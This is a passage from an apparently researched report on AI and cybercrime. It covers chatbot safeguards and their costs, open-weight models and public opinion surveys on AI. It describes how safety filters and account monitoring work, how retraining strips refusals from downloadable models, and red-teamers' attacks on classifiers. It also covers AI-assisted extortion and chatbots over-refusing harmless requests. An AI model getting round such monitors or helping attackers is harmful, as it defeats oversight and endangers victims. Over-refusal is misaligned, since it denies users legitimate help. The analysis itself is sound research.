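$$L = A \times n \times s \times d,$$

where $A$ is the number of attackers, $n$ is the number of attacks that each one makes, $s$ is the share that succeed and $d$ is the average damage from a successful attack. New offenders raise $A$ and faster work raises $n$. A new kind of attack would mainly raise $s$, because defenders wouldn't be ready for it. The number of breaches is $A \times n \times s$, so a count like Japan's can't show which of the three has risen, and it leaves out $d$ altogether.

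There is good evidence that attackers are working faster. The NCSC, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all describe this, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike give times in minutes. Speed does not translate directly into damage, though. Storm-0940's 151,000 failed logins are an example of a huge number of attempts with a tiny success rate. Cheaper attacks also change who is worth attacking, since a small company that was not worth a week of a skilled hacker's time may be worth an hour of an AI agent's.

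The evidence that AI has created more offenders is much weaker. The ransomware seller Anthropic described is a convincing individual case, but Hughes and colleagues found that coding assistants mostly helped people who already had skills. Rapid7 saw a sharp rise in lower-level intrusions but no rise in severe ones. New attackers with little skill could explain that pattern, but so could experienced criminals automating attacks on easy targets. Agents require less skill than the assistants in the Hughes study, so AI may now help novices more than it did then. Nobody has published a count of attackers that would settle the question.

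The NCSC has found no new kinds of attack so far, and in its annual review (*NCSC's The impact of AI on cyber threat (2026)*) it expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups more than their goals. The Ukrainian malware queried a language model as it ran, and analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly write new software for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. These new features change how attackers work and hide, but the victims' weaknesses are familiar.

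This may not last. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaws. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risk as a result. The test measured what the models can do and is not evidence that criminals have used models this way.

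Total losses have probably grown, if only because more attacks have succeeded. It is less clear that the average attack does more damage. Rapid7's severe incidents stayed level, while Sophos billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents, so its cases took more work to clean up. In Japan, 588 of the 830 breaches affected fewer than 100,000 people each, but four affected more than 10 million each. A few cases that large determine the average, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

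One story from the Reuters survey suggests that the number of victims a gang can handle may limit losses, regardless of defences. An American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. Agents can speed up break-ins, but this gang apparently still needed people to collect the money.

### Defenders' use of the same tools

Defenders adopted AI early. Sophos (2025) surveyed 400 IT leaders and found that 65% had adopted generative AI for security, though 89% worried that flaws in such tools could put their organisations at risk.

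Their clearest success has been finding flaws before attackers do. In his speech of 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, so finding one flaw can prevent a great many attacks.

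But users still have to install a patch, and publishing it can show attackers where to look. Google said in November that it had found an exposed server running an AI system designed to exploit weaknesses before companies could patch them. Okeke quoted Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, as saying that organisations had to either patch at machine speed and risk outages or leave their systems exposed. Both problems arose that autumn. European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and Johnson linked some of the American outages in November to hurried patching.

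Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. An attacker whose agent fails on 99 targets still benefits if it succeeds on one, while a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down one hospital system in a hundred has caused a serious problem. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported his conclusion that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. In December, the FBI advised a compromise in which defenders contain attacks automatically but a human approves payments.

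The NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. That is encouraging about the technology, but the organisations had known about many of the weaknesses involved for years. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compared the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. If he is right, AI could leave computer systems safer in the end, but organisations with old software and few staff to repair it would suffer most of the losses first.

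## What protections were added later, and what did they cost?

At launch, ChatGPT was trained to refuse harmful requests and had a filter for hateful text and a warning that it could be wrong. The large chatbot companies have since strengthened these protections and added others, mostly against deliberate misuse.

| Layer | November 2022 | Late 2026 | Harms it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
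| Training data | Light filtering of toxic text | Some developers also remove material on dangerous subjects, such as cyberattacks | Hate speech, malicious code |
| Trained behaviour | Comply or refuse | Partial answers within safety limits, and use of web search | All three |
| Filters on requests and answers | Hate, sex, violence and self-harm | Newer filters also look for dangerous technical help | Hate speech, malicious code |
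| Accounts | Some monitoring | Investigations, bans and regular threat reports | Disinformation, malicious code |
| Access | Open to anyone who signed up | Identity checks or invitations for some models | Malicious code |
| Outside rules | General law | Some laws and voluntary commitments for the most powerful models | Mainly malicious code |

### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

A chatbot that can only comply or refuse has to guess the user's intent from the wording of the request. This works badly in computer security, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI changed its training to deal with this. In one example, OpenAI's model o3 received two requests for the same details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It answered the one that read like a technical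 exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

The new method, safe completion, judges the answer more than the user's presumed intentions. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. In the reinforcement learning that follows, OpenAI scores each reply for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

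$$r = h \times s.$$

Multiplying the scores keeps a high helpfulness score from making up for a low safety score. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets nothing, however useful it is. A flat refusal is safe but gets almost nothing because it helps nobody. A safe overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets 0.6, so the model learns to help as far as it safely can.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Its models used to refuse anything that came close to advice on wrongdoing, but the test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The models can give a broad overview of well-known methods to someone who asks how car thieves work, but they still refuse someone who announces a plan to hurt people.

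Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, the first model OpenAI trained this way, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was more capable overall, so the new method may not account for all of the improvement.

For a fairer test, they also trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, it did better on hate speech and slightly worse on illegal activity, though the extra failures were probably mild. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models on prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.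 They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, and the other model's 30% of the time.

The main gain is therefore in helpfulness, with safety at least as good overall. OpenAI reported results for hate speech, hacking, erotic content and sensitive personal information, but not for disinformation. That is a significant gap, given how readily GPT-4 wrote false articles for NewsGuard.

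*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping more of the old approach. The model would still either comply or refuse, but it would explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives. This is less helpful to legitimate users, but it avoids the risk that a supposedly harmless overview helps an attacker more than the developer expected.

### Fewer invented answers

Neither approach does much to reduce hallucination, because invented answers usually come in response to harmless questions. The main protection added against hallucination is web search. The chatbot writes a query, receives the text of some pages and predicts its answer using both that text and what its weights stored during training.

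The news audits suggest that search works well when it finds the right page. When it doesn't, the model can repeat mistakes and propaganda from other sources instead of making things up.

Developers have also tried to train models to invent less. Moonshot, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its Kimi models, reported that the share of false claims on its own stress test fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, warned that these were not everyday error rates, because the company had deliberately chosen difficult prompts. The fall of almost two-thirds is still encouraging, but its cause is unclear because Moonshot credited its gains in general to more and better reinforcement learning.

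### Filters that read the whole exchange

Some newer filters screen for dangerous technical help, which ChatGPT's launch filter did not cover. The best-documented ones are Anthropic's. Anthropic writes rules for what its models may and may not help with, generates artificial examples from those rules, and trains separate classifiers on the examples. The classifiers check the user's request and the model's answer, and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

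*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations, about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign. An initial check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. The initial check needs very little because it reuses calculations the model has already made. The classifier reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless by itself.

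In a trial, the new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. It needed about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that put every exchange through one large classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

Those questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so this evidence doesn't directly concern any of the three harms. Malicious code is probably harder to filter, because programmers ask about security flaws every day, while few people have an innocent need for detailed instructions on making a nerve agent.

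Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

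In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so holding back products was costly, which makes the admission about its filters more credible. But the company also benefits from a reputation for restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many people had joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that this put pressure on competitors to copy them.

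### Watching accounts and choosing users

A filter checks one exchange at a time, and many requests look innocent until an investigator sees what else the user has asked for. Companies therefore look for suspicious patterns across conversations and accounts, and ban the people responsible. This works best against disinformation campaigns and malicious code, because producing them usually takes many requests, but it doesn't protect users from facts the chatbot invents.

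Threat reports are the best public evidence that monitoring works, though they can't show how many offenders companies miss. Companies also catch some offenders late, as Anthropic did with the criminal who used Claude Code for extortion, and banned groups can return.

Companies can also limit who gets the most dangerous abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fewer restrictions once they verify their identity. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Such schemes rely on evidence of who users are instead of guesses about their intentions. It is hard to measure whether they prevent attacks, because nobody knows what the excluded users would have done.

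### Rules from outside

Until recently, companies chose nearly all of these protections themselves. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, encourages companies to accept outside evaluators. Johnson reported that Anthropic already has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company with "employee-like access".

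Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei was calling for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November he added that the government should be able to block the training or release of models that were too capable for their safeguards. Binding rules would solve a problem for companies, since one that delays a model by itself may lose customers to a less careful one. They would also suit Anthropic, which has already paid for many of the measures its rivals would have to adopt.

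Of the three harms, only malicious code is clearly on Amodei's list. Rules against false or hateful text would be much harder to write in the United States, where the Constitution protects most such speech. It is too early to tell whether any of the new laws has reduced harm.

### Models that anyone can download

Users can still circumvent all of these safeguards, and some don't apply to downloadable models. A provider's filter is a separate program that runs on the provider's servers. When someone downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer, the provider never receives their requests, so it can't check them or ban the user. It also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

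A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals, but the new owner can retrain it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Deep Ignorance* that existing methods had struggled to make such protections last beyond a few dozen steps of retraining meant to remove them. Some downloadable models refuse few harmful requests to begin with. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it helped with offensive hacking "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

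This leaves filtering the training data as the most promising lasting protection, because it is harder to bring out knowledge that a model never acquired. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then checked some of them again. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks, and they withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, over ten times as many as models with other protections. But they could still use such information if it was supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

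Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. The company had noticed that its models were getting better at exploiting software flaws as it trained them further, although, in Maier's account, nobody had set out to teach them this. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave the results of the company's test on real software flaws:

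| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor by about a sixth, from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7. The released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

Filtering did less here than in the biology experiment, probably for two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so the knowledge already in K3 would have carried over. Second, hacking is largely a programming skill. A developer can delete documents about a particular biological virus without making a model worse at history, but a model that is very good at finding ordinary bugs will also find many that attackers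 can use.

Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro does not extend what the most capable models can do, saying it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own count, K3.1 Pro was also behind DeepSeek's downloadable V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. If that is right, an attacker who wanted a downloadable model for hacking already had a slightly better one. However, Maier pointed out that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models because the test is internal. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the results with and without the cuts, since they make its own safeguard look weak.

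Downloadable models also limit what a closed provider's safeguards can achieve. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If a downloadable model can do the same things within that time, a filter on a closed model mainly delays misuse until then. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair their systems, but many of the weaknesses that attackers exploited in autumn 2026 were years old.

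### What users and defenders give up

The first drawback is that models refuse harmless requests. GPT-5 would not give the figures when asked the more neutral question about fireworks. Instead, it suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. That is a much better reply than a flat refusal, but someone preparing a licensed display would still lack the figures, which the older model would have given them.

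When dangerous requests are rare, most of what a filter flags can be harmless, as with OpenAI's early hate speech filter. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A filter that flags 0.05% of traffic will flag 50 exchanges in 100,000, of which at least 49 are harmless. Most users will never notice, because the false alarms mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security researchers. Some may move to a downloadable model with fewer protections.

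Monitoring takes away some of users' privacy. To recognise an influence operation or a ransomware seller, a company has to store and search conversations, and its staff have to read some of the results. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and most of them have done nothing to justify an investigation. Identity checks reduce privacy further by attaching a verified name to those conversations.

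Restricted release slows defenders as well as attackers. A hospital could use a strong model to find flaws in its old computer system, but it is less likely than a large technology company to get early access. Moonshot used this to argue for open models, which can help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. The argument is reasonable, although the same model can help an attacker find the same flaws, and the hospital still needs staff to fix them.

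Finally, these protections give the provider a lot of power. The same company writes the rules, interprets them, decides who counts as a trusted professional and closes the accounts of people it thinks have broken them. It can also change what a chatbot tells millions of people, as xAI did through Grok's system prompt. Amodei's proposals would subject companies to tests by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license. The tests could show whether a company's safeguards work, but a security researcher whose account was closed by mistake would still depend on the company to restore it.

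## Did criticism grow as the novelty faded?

Criticism of AI grew after ChatGPT's launch, but the timing doesn't fit well with the idea that people would turn critical once the novelty wore off. Concern among Americans jumped within about eight months, when chatbots were still new. It then stayed level for three years, while the share of adults who used ChatGPT more than doubled. Twitter posts about ChatGPT became less negative during much of the period when concern was rising. Part of the explanation is that each measure of criticism covers different people with different complaints.

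### Posts about ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT*, Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 334,808 tweets that used the hashtag #ChatGPT between the chatbot's launch and 9 February 2023. They used a language model trained on tweets to label each collected tweet as negative (0), neutral (1) or positive (2). The weekly average peaked at about 1.15 around the new year, then slipped to about 1.10.

If $p$ is the share of positive tweets and $n$ the share of negative ones, the average is

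$$1 + p - n.$$

A fall of 0.05 means that the lead of positive tweets over negative ones shrank by five percentage points. The share of negative tweets was stable, so nearly all of the change came from a drop in the share of positive tweets and a rise in the share of neutral ones.

A second classifier sorted the tweets by emotion. Joy became less common, though it recovered a little after each update to ChatGPT, and surprise became more common. Before the second update, in January, surprised tweets were more often positive than negative (4,942 to 4,372). Afterward they were almost evenly split (5,065 to 5,093). This supports one premise of the novelty argument, that people enjoyed ChatGPT at first and then enjoyed it less.

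In *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023) applied the same sentiment classifier to a longer period, from 5 December 2022 to 10 June 2023. They analysed 314,645 tweets after removing duplicates, bots and advertisements. The negative share fell from 21.75% in December to 13.94% in June, while the positive share rose by about two points and the neutral share by nearly six.

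On Reddit, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Public sentiment analysis and topic modeling regarding ChatGPT in mental health*, found the opposite. They collected 18,315 posts from the site's ChatGPT forum that contained terms such as "therapy" or "mental health". Positive posts were the largest group until March 2023, and negative posts took over in April. In August the negative share reached 49.94%, its highest level. (The paper misprints some of these dates as 2024, but its data end on 23 August 2023.)

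The difference in period explains only some of this conflict, because the studies overlap from April to early June. The topic probably explains more. Koonchanok and colleagues found that tweets about education and healthcare became more positive, while those about jobs and cybersecurity began mostly negative and hardly changed. A forum discussion about using a chatbot as a therapist could easily become more negative while overall sentiment improved.

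The classifiers also differ. Cai and colleagues used one trained on product reviews, which gives each text one of five scores, and they counted only the middle score as neutral. That is probably why neutral posts were the rarest on Reddit and the most common on Twitter. The classifier rates the mood of a text, not the writer's opinion of ChatGPT. One post it labelled negative advised somebody to stop playing other people's game and invest their time elsewhere. Someone who described their depression and then thanked ChatGPT for helping might also have counted as a critic.

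The Twitter classifier also mislabelled many tweets. Leiter and colleagues checked 40 by hand and found nine wrong labels, mostly on neutral tweets. Koonchanok and colleagues checked 1,000 and found that the classifier correctly identified an average of 67.6% of the tweets in each class. It probably undercounted negative tweets. An error that stays the same from month to month changes the level of a trend but not its direction, so the fall in negative tweets is probably real. The fall would be misleading only if complaints became harder to recognise, for example because people grew more sarcastic.

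A bigger weakness of the Twitter studies is that they rely on the hashtag #ChatGPT, which people add to a tweet when they want others to find it. Marketing was one of the most common topics. A user who is quietly fed up with wrong answers has little reason to add the hashtag, so the studies are better evidence about the people promoting and discussing ChatGPT than about the public. They also end too early to settle whether criticism grew, because Twitter restricted researchers' access to its data in 2023, when the novelty had barely begun to fade.

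The best social media evidence that people criticize a chatbot less when they use it for play comes from *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023). The study extracted 93,623 prompts from ChatGPT screenshots posted on Twitter. Tweets showing poems, raps and pictures made of text characters tended to be positive, while tweets showing questions about COVID-19 or AI itself were the least positive. But tweets about COVID-19 were probably more negative than tweets about rap before ChatGPT existed, so the subject may explain the difference just as well as the purpose does.

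### Headlines

*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) found more positive than negative headlines in early news coverage of AI, despite the critical articles about Galactica and ChatGPT's faults. It covered 10,902 English-language headlines from 100 popular outlets, dated between 23 November 2022 and 29 March 2023. The number of headlines rose from 748 in December to 2,716 in February, and much of the coverage was business news. In the cleaned set, "stock" appeared 396 times, "job" 172 times and "bias" 36 times.

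Karanouh measured tone with VADER, a program that scores text using a word list and rules. When Koonchanok and colleagues tested VADER on their tweets, it identified about 51% of each class correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. That is too inaccurate to reveal much about small differences in tone. The headlines also stop four months after the launch, so they can serve as a baseline for measuring a change in tone but can't show whether one happened.

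Favourable coverage of AI was not new. Karanouh cites a 2016 study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who found that New York Times articles about AI over 30 years had been positive two to three times more often than negative, even as worries about ethics, jobs and loss of control became more common. Coverage can therefore contain more criticism without becoming negative on average.

### The same question, year after year

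Repeated surveys are better suited to the question, because they reach people who never post about AI and they continue to 2026. The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table combines the overall results from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) with the results by age from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

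| Survey | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50 to 64 | More excited, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 9% |

Pew carried out the second survey between 12 and 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it comes close to measuring opinion before chatbots. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the results were almost the same, so the change in wording probably mattered little. Concern then rose by 14 points in less than eight months. The June 2026 survey, which had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, found the same result as the one from summer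 2023.

That is an early jump followed by a plateau, which looks more like a reaction to the arrival of chatbots than to the loss of their novelty. The jump coincided with the launch of GPT-4 and the uproar over Bing Chat's behaviour, but we can't tell from the survey question whether these events caused it.

Although overall concern plateaued, between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Results for a single age group are less precise than results for all adults, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Adults under 30 are the only age group in which concern clearly kept growing for years after the launch.

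A separate series of polls by the polling company Gallup and Bentley University shows a similar trend among young adults but a less steady one among Americans overall. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% in 2023 to 27%, then rose to 36% and then 47%.

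The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), in which 55% of Americans said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said it would do more good. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points since April 2025. Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 55% and Gallup's 39% may come from the answers each poll offered. In Gallup's survey, 52% said AI did equal amounts of harm and good, while Quinnipiac's published results list only "more good", "more harm" and a small group who didn't know or didn't answer.

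The increases that Gallup and Quinnipiac found since 2025 are the best survey evidence for the argument about novelty, because by then chatbots had been around for more than two years. Pew's result rose by only two points over roughly the same period. Some people may have become gloomier but kept enough excitement to choose Pew's "equally concerned and excited" option. Or Americans may now expect more harm from AI without feeling much more worried about it.

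Most of the long-running survey series are American, and opinion elsewhere may have developed differently. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the pollster YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. In four of the countries, more people expected AI to make their own lives better than worse. Pessimists about AI's effect on society clearly outnumbered optimists in three, including the United States. Respondents in Japan and Argentina tended to be more positive than those in Denmark, France, Britain and the United States.

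The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) extended the survey to nine countries. A summary with the same title on the research notes site fg-zettelkasten (2026) describes attitudes to AI in journalism as cautious and largely unchanged since 2024. Meanwhile, in the six countries with earlier data, the share of people using AI weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026.

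### Do people who use chatbots criticise them less?

Most people who use chatbots for facts or news trust them. Simon (2026), one of the three sceptics behind *Misinformation reloaded?*, reports 2026 figures from a Reuters Institute survey he ran with two colleagues in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. Of those who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who had used it for news. But only 21% said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% cited speed and ease. Convenience could therefore keep people using a chatbot even if they noticed its mistakes.

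Pew's survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 51% never used chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of these non-users gave distrust of the information as a reason. 45% of non-users, or about 23% of all American adults, called it a major reason. Lack of interest and worries about personal data were more common reasons.

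This gap doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it, because people who distrust chatbots are less likely to start using one, and users who get too many bad answers may stop. Both would leave a group of satisfied users even if nobody changed their mind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they first used a chatbot.

Comparisons between groups give conflicting hints. Miyazaki and colleagues found that people in occupations more exposed to AI tended to be more positive about it. For chatbots the correlation was 0.73, or 0.56 without illustrators, who were very hostile because companies had trained AI on their artwork without permission. However, the exposure scores measure how closely AI's abilities match the tasks in a job, not how much anyone uses it. By contrast, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans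 and AI 2026* that 66% of adults under 30 in the February 2026 survey used chatbots, more than in any other age group, yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

Even if using chatbots softens opinions, the effect might not show up in the national figures. Suppose using a chatbot made a person 20 percentage points less likely to be concerned. Chatbot use in the United States rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Overall concern would then have fallen by only about three points (16% of 20), which a little bad news about AI could easily offset.

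One question in the same survey comes close to measuring complaints about falsehoods. Asked how chatbots affected how well informed they were, 28% of all adults said chatbots helped and 5% said they hurt. Very few users therefore feel misinformed, but this is weak evidence that they are well informed, because someone who believes a chatbot's false answer will count it as help.

### Official inquiries

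Official criticism also came early. Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, and when it lifted the ban in April, Italy became that month's most common topic in the tweets Koonchanok and colleagues studied. In July 2023, the Washington Post reported that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI over risks to people's data and reputations, including false statements about them. That was less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that regulators don't always wait for the excitement to pass before they react.

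The inquiries have since multiplied. In September 2025 the FTC asked seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

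A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing. The number of inquiries also depends on agencies' priorities and budgets, so it is a crude measure of the amount of criticism. The inquiries' topics are more informative. The 2023 inquiry clearly covered chatbot falsehoods, and the 2025 one was mainly about children. The 2026 inquiry could cover malicious code if the documents on safety incidents and safeguards concern hacking, but the published descriptions are too broad to tell.

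### What people are worried about

Most survey questions ask about AI in general, so a rise in concern could have nothing to do with falsehoods, hate speech or malicious code. The most useful breakdown comes from Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Pew asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) lists the most common answers, and New Space Economy (2025) adds the figure for jobs. The last column multiplies each share by 57%.

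| Main reason for seeing high risks | Share of those who see high risks | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Loss of control over AI | 17% | 10% |
| Crime and other malicious uses | 11% | 6% |
| Job losses | 9% | 5% |

At most about one American in six gave a main reason related to misinformation or malicious use, and even this overstates the criticism of chatbots. The answers about accurate information included the difficulty of telling real material from AI-made material, which applies to pictures and videos as well as text. Pew's printed example of malicious use was about faking people's faces and voices, not about code. Hate speech does not appear among these reasons.

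The results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Only 9% of those who saw high risks volunteered job losses as their main reason, but when Pew asked directly in 2026, 71% of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. The same share thought AI would make their personal information less secure. People can have many worries about AI but name only one when asked for their main concern.

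Asking people directly about falsehoods also gets a much bigger response. In October 2023, YouGov asked 1,147 Americans how likely chatbots were to give false information about the news. According to NewsGuard's *Few Americans Trust Generative AI Models to Avoid Spreading Misinformation* (2023), 52% said fairly or very likely and 10% said unlikely. NewsGuard paid for the survey, and it sells AI companies data meant to reduce such errors, so it benefits from public distrust. The figures are plausible, given how often chatbots repeated false claims in NewsGuard's tests that year, but a single survey can't show whether distrust was growing.

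Worries about jobs did increase as young adults became more critical of AI. The share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 62% to 75% in a single year in Gallup's. Pew's earlier work found that young adults largely expect AI to make creativity and personal connection harder. These are group averages, so they don't prove that the people who became worried about work are the ones who turned against AI. But worry about jobs is a much better documented explanation for the change than anything chatbots have said about the news or minorities.

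The early tweets contain some complaints about falsehoods. Leiter and colleagues read 20 negative tweets from January 2023 and found that 13 expressed frustration with the model, including worries about factual errors and about whether people could detect text written by ChatGPT. A few mentioned bias or misinformation. But Miyazaki and colleagues did not find hallucination to be a major topic in about three million tweets up to March 2023. They thought it might become more prominent as more people used the technology.

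There is one early sign that criticism grew. Of the topics Koonchanok and colleagues followed, only tweets about lawyers became both more negative and less positive. They attributed this to hesitation about trusting ChatGPT with legal work. Their data end about two weeks after the New York brief with cases invented by ChatGPT made the news.

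## Does more criticism mean more harm?

Polls and complaints show how people feel about chatbots, but not how often chatbots do harm. In the earlier formula for complaints, $C = N \times h \times q$, $N$ is the number of conversations, $h$ is the harm rate, and $q$ is the share of harmful outputs that people report. Complaints can increase while $h$ falls if $N$ or $q$ rises enough.

### A worked example

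All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Conversations a month | Harm rate | Share reported | Harmful outputs | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Safer chatbot, much more use | 10 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 | 500 |
| Same chatbot, more attention | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Worse chatbot | 10 million | 1 in 200 | 1% | 50,000 | 500 |

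In the second row, the harm rate has fallen twentyfold, so any one conversation is much safer than before, but harmful outputs have risen fiftyfold and reports fivefold. In the third row, the only change is that people are paying more attention. In the fourth, the chatbot has become five times worse. Someone who knows only that reports rose from 100 to 500 can't tell which of these happened.

Dividing reports by conversations gives $h \times q$, the rate of harm multiplied by the share of harms that people report, rather than $h$ alone. In the second row, reports fall 200-fold, from 1 per 100,000 conversations to 1 per 20 million. The rate of harm fell only 20-fold, but people also became ten times less likely to report what they see.

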